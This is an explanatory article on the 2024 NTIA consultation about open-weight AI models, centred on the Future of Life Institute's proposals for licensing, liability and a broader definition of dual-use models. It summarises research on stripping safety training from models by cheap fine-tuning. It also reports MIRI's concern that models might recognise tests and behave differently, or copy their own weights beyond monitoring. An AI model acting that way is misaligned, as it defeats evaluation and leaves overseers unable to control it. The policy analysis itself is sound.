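# The Future of Life Institute's 2024 comments to NTIA on open-weight AI models

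## The 2024 US consultation on open-weight AI models

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how the federal government should treat powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. President Biden had called for the consultation the previous October in an executive order on AI. NTIA received 332 written comments, including one from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. NTIA published its report to the President in July 2024.

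The trade-off arises because publishing a model's weights lets other people study, adapt and run the model without permission, which also means the developer can no longer stop them.

### Model weights and what release changes

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by running it through billions of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm processes huge quantities of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. In the press release that opened the consultation, NTIA (2024) explained that having the finished weights matters because it removes the need to train the model from scratch. Since training is the expensive part, anyone who downloads the weights gets most of what the developer paid for.

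An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Many leading developers keep their weights private, and people use these closed models through a website or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another), where they see only the inputs and outputs. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Developers can also choose an arrangement between open and closed. Under structured access, a developer lets chosen users work with a model on set conditions, for example by giving the weights only to vetted researchers. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and watches for problems along the way.

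NTIA's July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), describes three main consequences of publishing a model's weights.

Other people can modify an open-weight model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also compress the model to fit on cheaper hardware, or merge several models into one. All of this takes far less skill and computing power than training a new model. But if a developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests, a user with the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove the refusals, then pass the altered copy on. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened safeguards by accident. Users of closed models can also get around safeguards with certain prompts ("jailbreaks"), and some developers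 sell fine-tuning as a service, but the operator of a closed model can screen what people send and tighten its defenses afterwards.

The developer also can no longer monitor the model or take it back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the files, but not the copies people have already made. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. A limited release may also spread beyond its intended users. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's LLaMA 1 release of March 2023 as evidence that restrictions on who may use a set of weights are hard to enforce. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but cannot make downstream users install it.

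Finally, users can run the model privately, on their own machines or on rented ones. This lets a hospital or a bank use it without sending confidential records to the developer, but it also lets a criminal use it without the developer seeing the requests. How private this is depends on where the model runs. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between a user's own computer, a general cloud service and a specialized hosting platform. A specialized host at least knows which model it is serving and could help the developer monitor its use. Heavily used and very large models tend to run in commercial data centers, whose operators can be served with legal demands. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the biggest ones of 2026 takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mostly from well-resourced actors.

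These consequences include benefits as well as risks. Some research on how models work internally needs direct access to the weights. Scientists repeating an experiment need a model that its developer cannot retire, and small firms can build on a model they could not afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues derive both the benefits and the dangers from the same few properties, so it is hard to design a rule that keeps the benefits and removes the dangers.

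### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) published it two days later. Another order revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to a note in CounselStack's edition of the US Code.

Section 4.6 dealt with open weights. Biden acknowledged there that publishing weights can do a great deal for innovation, and warned that it also creates serious security risks, for instance when someone strips out a model's safeguards. He gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, 270 days to do two things, which put the deadline in late July 2024. One was to consult the public. The consultation had to cover:

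- the risks from people fine-tuning these models or stripping out their safeguards
- the benefits for innovation and research, including research on AI safety
- possible ways of managing both, whether voluntary, regulatory or international

The other was to send the President a report with policy recommendations.

The section applied to what the order called "dual-use foundation models". To meet the definition, a model must be trained on broad data, be useful across a wide range of contexts, and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" (roughly, weights). It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The definition includes self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, only as something such models "generally" use.

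The order gives three examples of that last condition:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The definition covers a model even if its developer ships it with safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses. It also covers models that someone could easily modify for those uses. Both details matter for open weights, and they make sense if users can remove the safeguards.

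The size requirement is harder to defend. NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside its remit, but listed this as a limitation of its report because better training methods keep letting smaller models match older, larger ones. NTIA also seems to have read the danger condition loosely. It counted Mixtral 8x7b as a dual-use foundation model even though it found that no current model, open or closed, helped people toward weapons of mass destruction more than information already on the internet did. Perhaps it had the cyber example or the "easily modified" clause in mind. In practice, the consultation covered large general-purpose models with downloadable weights, including ones that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

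Unlike section 4.6, section 4.2 imposed duties on companies. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of potential dual-use foundation models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected their weights and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Section 4.2 did not forbid companies to publish weights.

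NTIA could not restrict the release of model weights. It describes its job as "advising the President on telecommunications and information policy issues", and section 4.6 asked it for recommendations. Any limit would have required further action by someone with the legal power to impose it. Commenters who wanted restrictions and those who feared them were therefore both trying to influence NTIA's advice.

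### The request for comment

NTIA announced its request on 21 February 2024. The notice appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, and comments were due by 27 March. Thirty days was a short time to answer about forty questions, but NTIA told commenters that they could answer only the ones they wanted and could raise others. It posted the comments publicly under docket number NTIA-2023-0009.

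The questions in NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) begin with a gap in the order. Biden had written about weights that are "widely available" without defining the phrase, beyond giving public posting on the internet as an example. NTIA asked whether the test should be a level of distribution, say 10,000 recipients or a million, and if not, what it should be. The rest of the questions cover a lot of ground. The ones that matter most for the dispute over open weights are these:

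- How long after the release of a closed model does an open model of similar performance appear, and how will that interval change?
- What risks do widely available weights create, and how do they compare with the risks of closed models and of other software and information sources?
- What do open weights contribute to competition, research, safety and national security?
- Can anyone regain control of weights that have already spread, at what cost, and how reliably?
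- What part should the US government play in setting standards, or in supporting or restricting the availability of weights?
- Should hosting services carry models that fail to meet safety standards, and who should write the standards?
- Is the amount of computing power used in training, such as the order's 10^26 operations, a useful long-term threshold for risk?

The question about the interval matters because its length affects how much warning the government gets. If open models trail closed ones by years, the government can watch the closed models for dangerous abilities and still have time to prepare, but it can't if they trail by only weeks.

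NTIA worded its request neutrally. It wrote several paragraphs on how open models might help small businesses, medicine and scientific research, then a shorter passage on the harms, including disinformation campaigns, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and attacks that people develop on open models and then use against closed ones. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in the press release that AI "carries incredible opportunity" in the right hands but can threaten public safety in the wrong ones.

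On 5 April, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 comments. It also held two public events before writing the report. Commenters were self-selected, so counting those for and against restriction would not show what the public thought.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model's weights adds beyond that of closed models and existing technologies. If a would-be poisoner can learn from a model only what a search engine would have turned up, the model's marginal risk for poisoning is close to zero, even if its answer looks alarming.

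Kapoor and colleagues built an assessment method around this idea in a paper dated 27 February 2024, the day after the formal notice. Many of them then signed a comment to NTIA, published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), that urged the agency to center its report on marginal risk. Their method has five steps. For phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords, an assessor would first specify who is attacking whom and how (the threat model), then describe existing phishing and the filters that already catch it. The assessor would next look for evidence that open models make phishing worse, consider how well defenses could adapt to the extra attacks, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer. Showing that a model can write a convincing phishing email would complete only part of this assessment.

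Judging an open model by the risk it adds to what already exists is hard to object to in principle, and NTIA found that commenters generally accepted this approach, but the result depends on what the model is compared with. An open model may add only a little risk compared with an equally capable closed model that gives dangerous help to anyone who can jailbreak it, but a lot compared with a search engine. For policies that would restrict release, NTIA also counted only the risk that a future model would add to that of open models already in circulation. This is reasonable for a rule that can't affect models people have already downloaded, but many releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot. NTIA did caution that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

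The other difficulty is timing, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. Evidence of a serious marginal risk may therefore arrive only after the weights are public. The developer of a closed model could respond by restricting access, but the developer of an open model could not recall the weights.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. According to its page *Our mission*, it aims to steer powerful technologies toward benefiting life and "away from extreme large-scale risks". It works on nuclear war, military AI and advanced AI in general. Volunteers ran it at first. According to *About us*, it now has more than 20 full-time staff, mostly in policy, outreach and grantmaking. It organized an early conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in 2015 and published the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines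 for AI development, in 2017.

FLI wrote to several federal agencies during this period and collects the letters on a page called *Engaging with AI Executive Orders*. They include responses to the White House budget office on the government's own use of AI, to the Bureau of Industry and Security on export controls, and to the federal cybersecurity agency on secure software design. The page does not list the comment to NTIA. The most closely related letter it lists is *FLI Response to NIST* (2024), which asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology for guidance on open-weight models and for a broader definition of "dual-use foundation model". It is dated 21 February 2024, the day NTIA announced its own request for comment.

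## What the Future of Life Institute argued

A search did not find the full text of FLI's comment to NTIA. The only direct evidence of its contents is a sentence from page 7 that NTIA quoted in its July report. FLI wrote that AI systems "claimed to be 'open' lie across a spectrum of access", and that each carries its own level of benefits and risks. The report has 286 endnotes, many of which quote commenters, but FLI appears only in the one for this quotation.

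It is unclear from the sentence whether FLI asked NTIA to limit the release of weights, or by what test. Google, Intel and several trade associations made much the same point as FLI, including the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents about 375 companies. SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) described openness as a gradient, with the weights as one component that a developer can share to varying degrees.

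FLI set out its views on limits in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dated five weeks before NTIA's deadline, and in a paper for the US Senate, dated just under twelve weeks after the deadline. The proposals below come from those two papers, though FLI may well have told NTIA similar things.

### Openness as a matter of degree

A developer can publish or withhold a model's weights, code, training data and documentation separately, and can attach conditions to each. As NTIA points out, a model can also be open at one stage and closed at another, for example when a company builds a private product on a public base model. This makes "open" a poor category for a rule. Suppose one developer publishes only its model's weights, while another withholds the weights but publishes its training data and thorough documentation. Outsiders can strip the safeguards from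 the first model but can't check what it learned from, while they can check what the second model learned from but can't strip its safeguards. For this reason, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) coined the term "open spectrum AI" in *Untangling AI Openness* to replace "open source AI".

Both supporters and opponents of limits can use the idea of a spectrum of openness. Supporters can say that intermediate options such as structured access provide many of the benefits of openness while leaving the developer some control. Opponents can answer that a single rule for all published weights is too crude, because each degree of openness has its own mix of effects. Those effects are also hard to forecast. For example, Tech Policy Press' *NTIA's Balanced Approach* says that published weights may create a competitive market for applications, but a few firms could still dominate other stages of AI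 development and cancel out the gain.

The spectrum also has a sharp break at the point where the public can download the weights. Before then, a developer can usually still cut off people's access, but afterward it can't. A smooth gradient therefore seems to describe the benefits of openness better than the risk of misuse. The number of people who can use a model matters too. *Beyond Release* (2025) treats access as a separate question from release and examines how the scale of access affects the ability to manage risks. A huge open-weight model that few people have the hardware to run may reach fewer users than a free chatbot with private weights.

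### The letter to NIST

In February 2024 NIST, which writes technical standards, was preparing a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations. FLI asked NIST to include recommendations on evaluating the risks of developing and releasing open-weight models. FLI wrote that removing safeguards from such a model by fine-tuning is "relatively trivial", which makes it "intractable" to set or enforce guidelines for developers who build on it. FLI added that the ease of removal had already helped harmful synthetic material spread.

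FLI was right that safeguards are easy to remove. NTIA cites *BadLlama*, a 2023 paper by Gade and colleagues, as showing that a user could strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping its performance. In the same year, Zhan and colleagues removed protections from GPT-4, a closed model, by fine-tuning it. But FLI's claim about enforcement goes too far. Regulators can't count on a model's own safeguards to constrain whoever builds on it, but they can still reach a company that sells a product based on an open model, because it has an address and customers, though anonymous users are much harder to reach.

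FLI also wanted to change the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Under the order, a model had to be large, general and trained on broad data, *and* be dangerous or easy to make dangerous. FLI proposed replacing the "and" with "or". It called this a slight modification, but the effect is large:

| Kind of model | Order 14110's wording | FLI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Large and general, with dangerous abilities | Covered | Covered |
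| Large and general, with no known dangerous abilities | Not covered | Covered |
| Small or specialized, with dangerous abilities | Not covered | Covered |
| Small or specialized, with no known dangerous abilities | Not covered | Not covered |

The case for covering small, dangerous models is strong. FLI expected new designs to need fewer parameters or more specialized data, and within a week Evo, a model trained on DNA, was an example. Released on 27 February 2024, it had about 7 billion parameters, too few to meet the order's definition regardless of its capabilities.

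Covering every large general model is harder to justify. FLI argued that these models often have "latent or unanticipated capabilities", so one that looks harmless at first may not be. That is true, but FLI wanted "rigorous safety standards" for all of them, so a developer would have to meet those standards because of what its model might turn out to do. The argument is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, which a developer can still withdraw.

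FLI wanted developers to bear most of the responsibility because they know the most about how a system was trained and are few enough for a government to oversee, whereas policing end users might require more invasive surveillance. FLI would still have held users liable for intentional misuse and harmful modifications. But it wrote that a developer whose safeguards others can easily circumvent should be treated like the maker of a defective product. Since FLI considered it trivial to remove safeguards from open weights, this seems to make almost any open-weight model that depends on safeguards for its safety a defective product, though FLI did not say so explicitly in the letter.

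### The Senate paper

On 15 May 2024, four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) thought they had left too much for Senate committees to work out, and on 17 June it published its own proposals. *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) describes a licensing system for the most advanced general-purpose AI that would apply whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights.

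A model would need an independent audit and a license for distribution if it passed any one of several thresholds. FLI's examples were:

- more than 10^25 computing operations in training
- more than 100 billion parameters
- more than 2 trillion tokens of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one)
- more than a set score on a test of capability or risk

FLI took its computing threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the executive order's threshold, from the EU's AI Act and estimated that fewer than ten existing systems exceeded it. That estimate doesn't cover FLI's parameter and token thresholds, which are much lower. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eighth of the computing threshold. A model with 8 billion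 parameters trained on slightly more than 2 trillion tokens would also need a license, even though it used only about a hundredth of 10^25 operations. FLI presented the figures as rough examples and wanted lighter rules for less capable systems. Still, the thresholds would have covered many more models than FLI's estimate suggests, including some that small developers could afford to train.

FLI thought computing power was the best available predictor of what a model can do before anyone tests it. But it wanted to use several measures because it thought a single one would miss dangerous models as training became more efficient, and would encourage developers to game it. NTIA cites a comparison from April 2024 in which Meta's new 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The capability test in FLI's list could catch a small, strong model like that, which limits on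 size would miss.

FLI argued that developers should have to demonstrate a system's "safety, security, and net public benefit" before releasing it. Auditors employed or accredited by the government could block a release, and a new federal authority would oversee the process. This test is very different from marginal risk, since a new model could fail it even if equally dangerous open models were already in circulation. FLI also acknowledged that the field had no established benchmarks for hazardous behavior and that measuring it took extensive testing. The burden of proof matters a lot when tests are this weak, because under FLI's rule a model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous stays unreleased.

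Three recommendations dealt specifically with open models. FLI wanted advanced open models to be tested thoroughly in secure environments suited to their level of risk. It wanted developers to be legally responsible for taking "all reasonable measures" to stop others from retraining their models for illegal activities, and for the resulting harm if they don't. It also wanted "public options" for AI, such as the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers computing power.

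The effect of the liability rule depends on what counts as reasonable. Researchers have tried training models to resist harmful fine-tuning and making them "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. FLI proposed a ban on training with the most dangerous biological research. But leaving data out offers limited protection once the weights are public. In a comment that NTIA quotes, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that within a month of Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. If no technical measure works well, a court could decide that the developer had done all it reasonably could, and the rule would have little effect. The court could also decide that the developer should have kept the weights private, which would bring the rule close to a ban on releasing weights.

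FLI wanted strict liability for developing the most advanced systems, meaning that the developer would pay for harm however careful it had been. For less capable systems above a lower threshold, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it showed otherwise. Few companies would publish the weights of a top model under those terms, since they would be liable for harm from uses they couldn't see or stop.

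FLI also supported the ENFORCE Act, a House bill on export controls, but asked for changes so that the "open publication of model weights" would not create loopholes, presumably because a company barred from exporting a model could still post it online for everyone. FLI also wanted computing providers to stop hosting models that they know facilitate harmful deepfakes. This would affect cloud companies that run open models for other people, but not someone running a copy on a laptop.

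FLI proposed public options in response to the concern that restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. It wanted the National AI Research Resource to "democratize AI development", and proposed federal money for secure places where academics and civil society groups could test and use models. This would help universities that can't afford the hardware, but it wouldn't offer the privacy or permanence of published weights.

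### One model through FLI's steps

Suppose a company has trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and wants to publish the weights. By the rule of thumb above, training took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Early tests suggest that the model, with its refusals removed, gives useful advice on growing viruses. FLI did not publish a single procedure for such a case, but its two papers fit together roughly like this:

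1. **Training data.** Under the Senate paper, the company could not have trained the model on the most dangerous dual-use research.
2. **Coverage.** The model passes the Senate paper's thresholds for compute, parameters and data, any one of which would be enough. It falls well short of the order's 10^26 operations.
3. **Red lines.** In the letter to NIST, FLI asked for limits fixed before each assessment, including limits on catastrophic harm. If the model crossed one, the company would have to fix the problem or stop the project.
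4. **Outside testers.** Also from the NIST letter, independent experts would get the exact model the company plans to release, with details of its safeguards and its internal test results. They could work on site under nondisclosure agreements.
5. **A secure environment.** The Senate paper adds testing in a setting suited to the risk. Because of the virus results, this would include a government-backed "sandbox" for AI and biology that was then in a draft defense bill.
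6. **The license.** Under the Senate paper, the company would then have to prove that release is safe and of net benefit to the public, and the auditors could refuse.
7. **After release.** Both papers would make the company liable for harm, and the Senate paper also calls for monitoring.

This model would probably fail at the third or sixth step. The same model might get a license as a closed service, because the company could screen requests about viruses and suspend users who made them. FLI's licensing rules don't single out open weights, but an open-weight model would have more trouble meeting them, because auditors could give little credit to safeguards that users can remove or to monitoring that can't cover private copies.

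## What other commenters argued and what NTIA concluded

FLI wanted developers to prove that an advanced model was safe before releasing it. Many of the commenters NTIA quotes wanted developers to be free to publish weights unless someone showed that this added serious risk. Others wanted the government to prepare limits for later, or to stop developers from publishing dangerous weights.

### The case against restrictions

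Opponents of restrictions could point to benefits people were already getting from open weights, while the most serious harms were still hypothetical. In Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), scholars from Stanford, Princeton and other institutions urged policymakers to increase those benefits and keep assessing the marginal risks. NTIA quotes them calling weights "essential" for several kinds of research into how models work and how to make them secure and safe.

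EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and publishes open models, cited as an example a study by Google researchers of how language models memorize harmful amounts of their training data. The researchers wrote in an early version of their paper that the work "would not have been possible" without EleutherAI's models and the dataset behind them. If Google's researchers needed open models, academics with no models of their own presumably need them more. But the example supports publishing training data as much as publishing weights.

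The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, made an economic and political case for open-weight models. CDT (2024) compared them with open-source software, citing a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist. Companies that built products on other firms' models complained to CDT in interviews that closed developers often changed the model or the terms of service, which made it hard to keep a product stable. CDT also worried that a few companies would decide what knowledge and expression people could get through AI. It admitted that openness does not always spread power, since Google had strengthened its position with an open-source browser and phone operating system.

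Databricks, a data and AI company with an open model of its own, told NTIA that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks, so the government should allow open weights "even at the frontier level". It thought the biggest risks would come from prohibiting open weights, including losses to science, competition and productivity. This position was defensible for the best models of March 2024, but it is much weaker as a rule for every future frontier model, because evidence that today's models add little risk is of little use in judging models with new abilities.

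RAND, a research institute, told NTIA roughly that structured access would preserve much of the benefit of publishing weights. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that academic labs develop most AI tools for biological design, and that many of them lack the time, money and equipment to run an API. A ban on publishing weights could mean that nobody outside those labs uses their models.

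### Preparing limits without imposing them

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the most detailed plan for later limits on open-weight models in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, dated 27 March 2024. The Center accepted marginal risk as the measure and agreed that it looked low at the time, citing several small studies in which people with access to leading language models did not plan biological attacks significantly better than people who had only a search engine.

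In one of those studies, by OpenAI, experts using GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on all five measures of planning, but not by a statistically significant margin. The Center took this as a sign that later models might help. If GPT-4 had made no difference and the five results were independent, all five would have favored it by chance about once in 32 tries. But the same experts probably produced all five results, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. OpenAI (2024) cited the same study to NTIA as showing "no significant marginal risk". That is a fair summary for GPT-4, but the Center's argument was about later models.

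The Center gave three further reasons not to wait for proof:

- Nobody had published a test of language models trained specifically on virology, or of language models working together with biological design tools.
- Machines were taking over more laboratory work, some of it for remote customers, so a lack of practical skill would protect less than it used to.
- Outsiders can undo a developer's precautions cheaply. Researchers at MIT spent $200 on computing to remove Llama-2-70B's safeguards against virology questions, including from users who said they planned to release a bioweapon.

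The Center asked the government to concentrate on models that could substantially help someone bring back a virus with pandemic potential that is extinct or exists only in labs, or create a new or enhanced agent that could start a pandemic. For such models, it suggested export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical data and have occasionally stopped people from publishing files inside the United States. It wanted the Commerce Department to work out which abilities would justify these controls, how to keep them narrow, and whether equally dangerous models would be available from places the US cannot control, but it did not want the department to impose them in 2024.

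That last condition may be the hardest to meet. The Australia Group, through which the US and other countries coordinate controls on biological weapons technology, exempts software "in the public domain". Unless its members changed that rule, companies in other countries might be free to publish software that American companies could not.

OpenAI's position was close to the Center's, but it wanted developers to act sooner. It supported releasing models both as open weights and through an API, and had done both. It thought developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should test for catastrophic risk and reduce any high risk before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. For an open release, the tests should include fine-tuning of the kind a malicious user might try. OpenAI would have exempted cheaper models, because testing could use up much of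 a small developer's budget and such models seemed unlikely to be catastrophic. That exemption could easily cover a specialized biology model, the kind the Center worried about.

OpenAI also argued that closed models let a developer respond to misuse. With Microsoft, it had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which it could not have done if they had been running the models on their own machines. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models, but the argument is sound. OpenAI still expected the abilities of frontier models to spread eventually. It suggested that developers of a model that proved dangerous warn critical infrastructure operators or limit access for a while, to give society time to strengthen its defenses.

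### Withholding dangerous weights

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted firmer limits. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended both improving forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive and keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human AI, proposed that developers release weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. It reasoned that a model that passes every test at release may turn out to be dangerous a year later, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model through better prompts, further training or software that lets it take actions. If the weights are public by then, the developer cannot undo the release.

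MIRI said that in a convincing test for misuse, evaluators, including some from outside the company, would try to get the model to help with a range of dangerous tasks, using every available method of improving it. If they failed and had good reason to think they had drawn out its full abilities, the model might be safe to release. Testing whether a model could cause harm by itself is harder, because it might recognize a test and behave differently. MIRI was particularly concerned about models that could copy their own weights to somewhere nobody monitors. A large developer might learn to prevent that, but a careless user with a downloaded copy might not try.

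MIRI thought the models of early 2024 were too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it did not call for limits on them. It saw their value for safety research as a reason to make them more open. For stronger models, it wanted the government to support giving researchers limited access, much as FLI later proposed in its Senate paper.

MIRI wrote that there was no way to know the true limits of a model's dangerous abilities, yet it was fairly confident that existing models were safe. A rough judgment may be good enough for a weak model and not for a strong one, but MIRI did not say at what level of ability it stops being enough. It thought the amount of computing power used in training was adequate for deciding which developers should share safety information, but would become less reliable over time. It estimated that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months.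 At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained at the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations with about 1.25 × 10^25.

### The free-speech objection

Several commenters, including CDT, Mozilla and the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, said that any US limit on publishing weights could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mozilla noted that US courts had repeatedly treated source code, the text that programmers write, as expressive, and thought a similar argument might cover weights. The Abundance Institute compared weights with object code, the machine-readable version of a program, because both convey information to a computer. On this view, publishing weights is speech, and the government needs a strong justification to stop it.

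The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption software in the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. United States*, an appeals panel ruled against export rules that kept a mathematician from publishing his encryption code, but the court withdrew the opinion in 1999 to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited both cases as warnings for its own export-control proposal.

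Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, published a reply in Lawfare on 4 April 2024, titled *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A court could reject a general right and still protect some publications of weights. The comparison with source code has a weakness, because a programmer can learn the author's ideas by reading code, but nobody can do that by reading a list of billions of numbers. However, researchers do study weights to learn how models work, so weights have some use in communication between people.

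NTIA left the question to the courts but suggested that a restriction would face fewer legal challenges if it targeted something non-expressive, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control. If so, a narrow rule on models that help with pandemic viruses would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing all large models.

### NTIA's test for marginal risk

NTIA used a stricter version of marginal risk than the one Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. A risk counted only if it met all three of these conditions:

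1. It is greater with open weights than with closed models of the same kind.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition.
3. It is greater than the risk from weights that developers have already released. NTIA considered this most relevant to policies that would restrict release.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. Its test excluded fake sexual images, one of the best-documented harms from open models. Open weights make this problem worse, because the operator of a closed image service can block requests for such images. But people make them with small models. The largest version of Stable Diffusion then in wide use had about 3 billion parameters, far below the order's minimum, and its weights were already public. The images therefore gave NTIA no reason to restrict large new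 open models. That is sensible, since a rule about large models would not have stopped the images, but it leaves the harm to some other policy.

A large open model would meet the test if, for example, it could coach a beginner through making a biological weapon when closed models would not and neither the internet nor any existing open model could. NTIA found no such model. It was less sure about cyberattacks. Hackers could already download capable attack tools for free and might not switch to open models, but these models could still increase the scale of attacks. NTIA thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing.

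### The choice between three policies

NTIA weighed three approaches for the federal government.

**Restricting weights** could mean a ban on publishing some models, export controls, licenses (as in FLI's plan), or a compulsory staged release. This might keep biological tools from people who would misuse them and slow rival countries. It would also make models harder to study and could push investment and talent abroad. The risk would remain if other countries kept releasing similar models.

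Monitoring and preparing would give the government time to hire experts and learn which risks were real, so that any later limits could be narrow. NTIA acknowledged that this would be expensive, burden companies with requests for information, and might achieve little if the government did it badly.

**Accepting or promoting openness** could mean leaving developers alone or supporting them with subsidies and government purchasing. It would impose the least regulation but leave the government less able to detect dangers early. A model that created a new biological or cyber threat could then reach anyone from a foreign state to an amateur.

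NTIA chose monitoring, finding too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate in 2024 or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would prevent the research needed to settle the question. The fact sheet issued with the report on 30 July sounded more favorable to open models, presenting the recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available (NTIA, 2024). NTIA did want the government to encourage open models, for example through subsidies, but it kept restrictions as an option.

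The finding was evenly balanced, but its effect was not. Developers could go on releasing weights that nobody can recall, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. Its plan depended on building that capacity in three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government would do its own research and support outside research. It would encourage audits of leading models and, where appropriate, require them, including for closed models whose abilities open ones might soon match. It would also decide which models should go through testing before their developers publish the weights. For each risk, it would keep a list of warning signs, the level at which each becomes worrying, and possible responses.
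2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would compare the warning signs with those levels and track how far open models trail closed ones. They would also develop better definitions than a count of parameters, taking account of training data, the kinds of information a model handles and its measured abilities.
3. **Act on it.** If a model's marginal risks substantially outweighed its marginal benefits, the government could restrict access to it. It could also leave the model alone and deal with the harm elsewhere, for instance with better email filters or controls on dangerous materials.

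NTIA proposed testing before release, which put it closer to OpenAI's position, and even to FLI's, than its refusal to recommend restrictions suggests. The difference is that NTIA did not say developers must pass the tests to get permission to release a model.

### A worked example from NTIA's appendix

In an appendix, NTIA showed how the steps might work for the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. Experts would test leading open and closed models and assess how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how hard it is to get the materials.

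The answers lead to a cell in a grid. "Models" means restricting particular classes of models, both open weights and access to closed models. "Materials" means restricting what the weapon is made from. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on further training of closed models on certain data, such as biological or chemical data.

| Source of materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
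|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
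| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Suppose the tests show that someone with a specialized master's degree could use a language model to make the weapon, with materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The government should then consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If it required licenses to buy or sell the materials, the case would move to the bottom row of the grid, where no further action is required, and the weights could stay public. But if a later model could guide a hobbyist in making the same weapon despite the licensing, restricting models would be the only option left in the grid.

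NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists. The grid still shows why timing matters. If experts first find the ability in a model that is already open, restricting its weights comes too late, and some cells in the bottom row offer no other option.

### The positions compared

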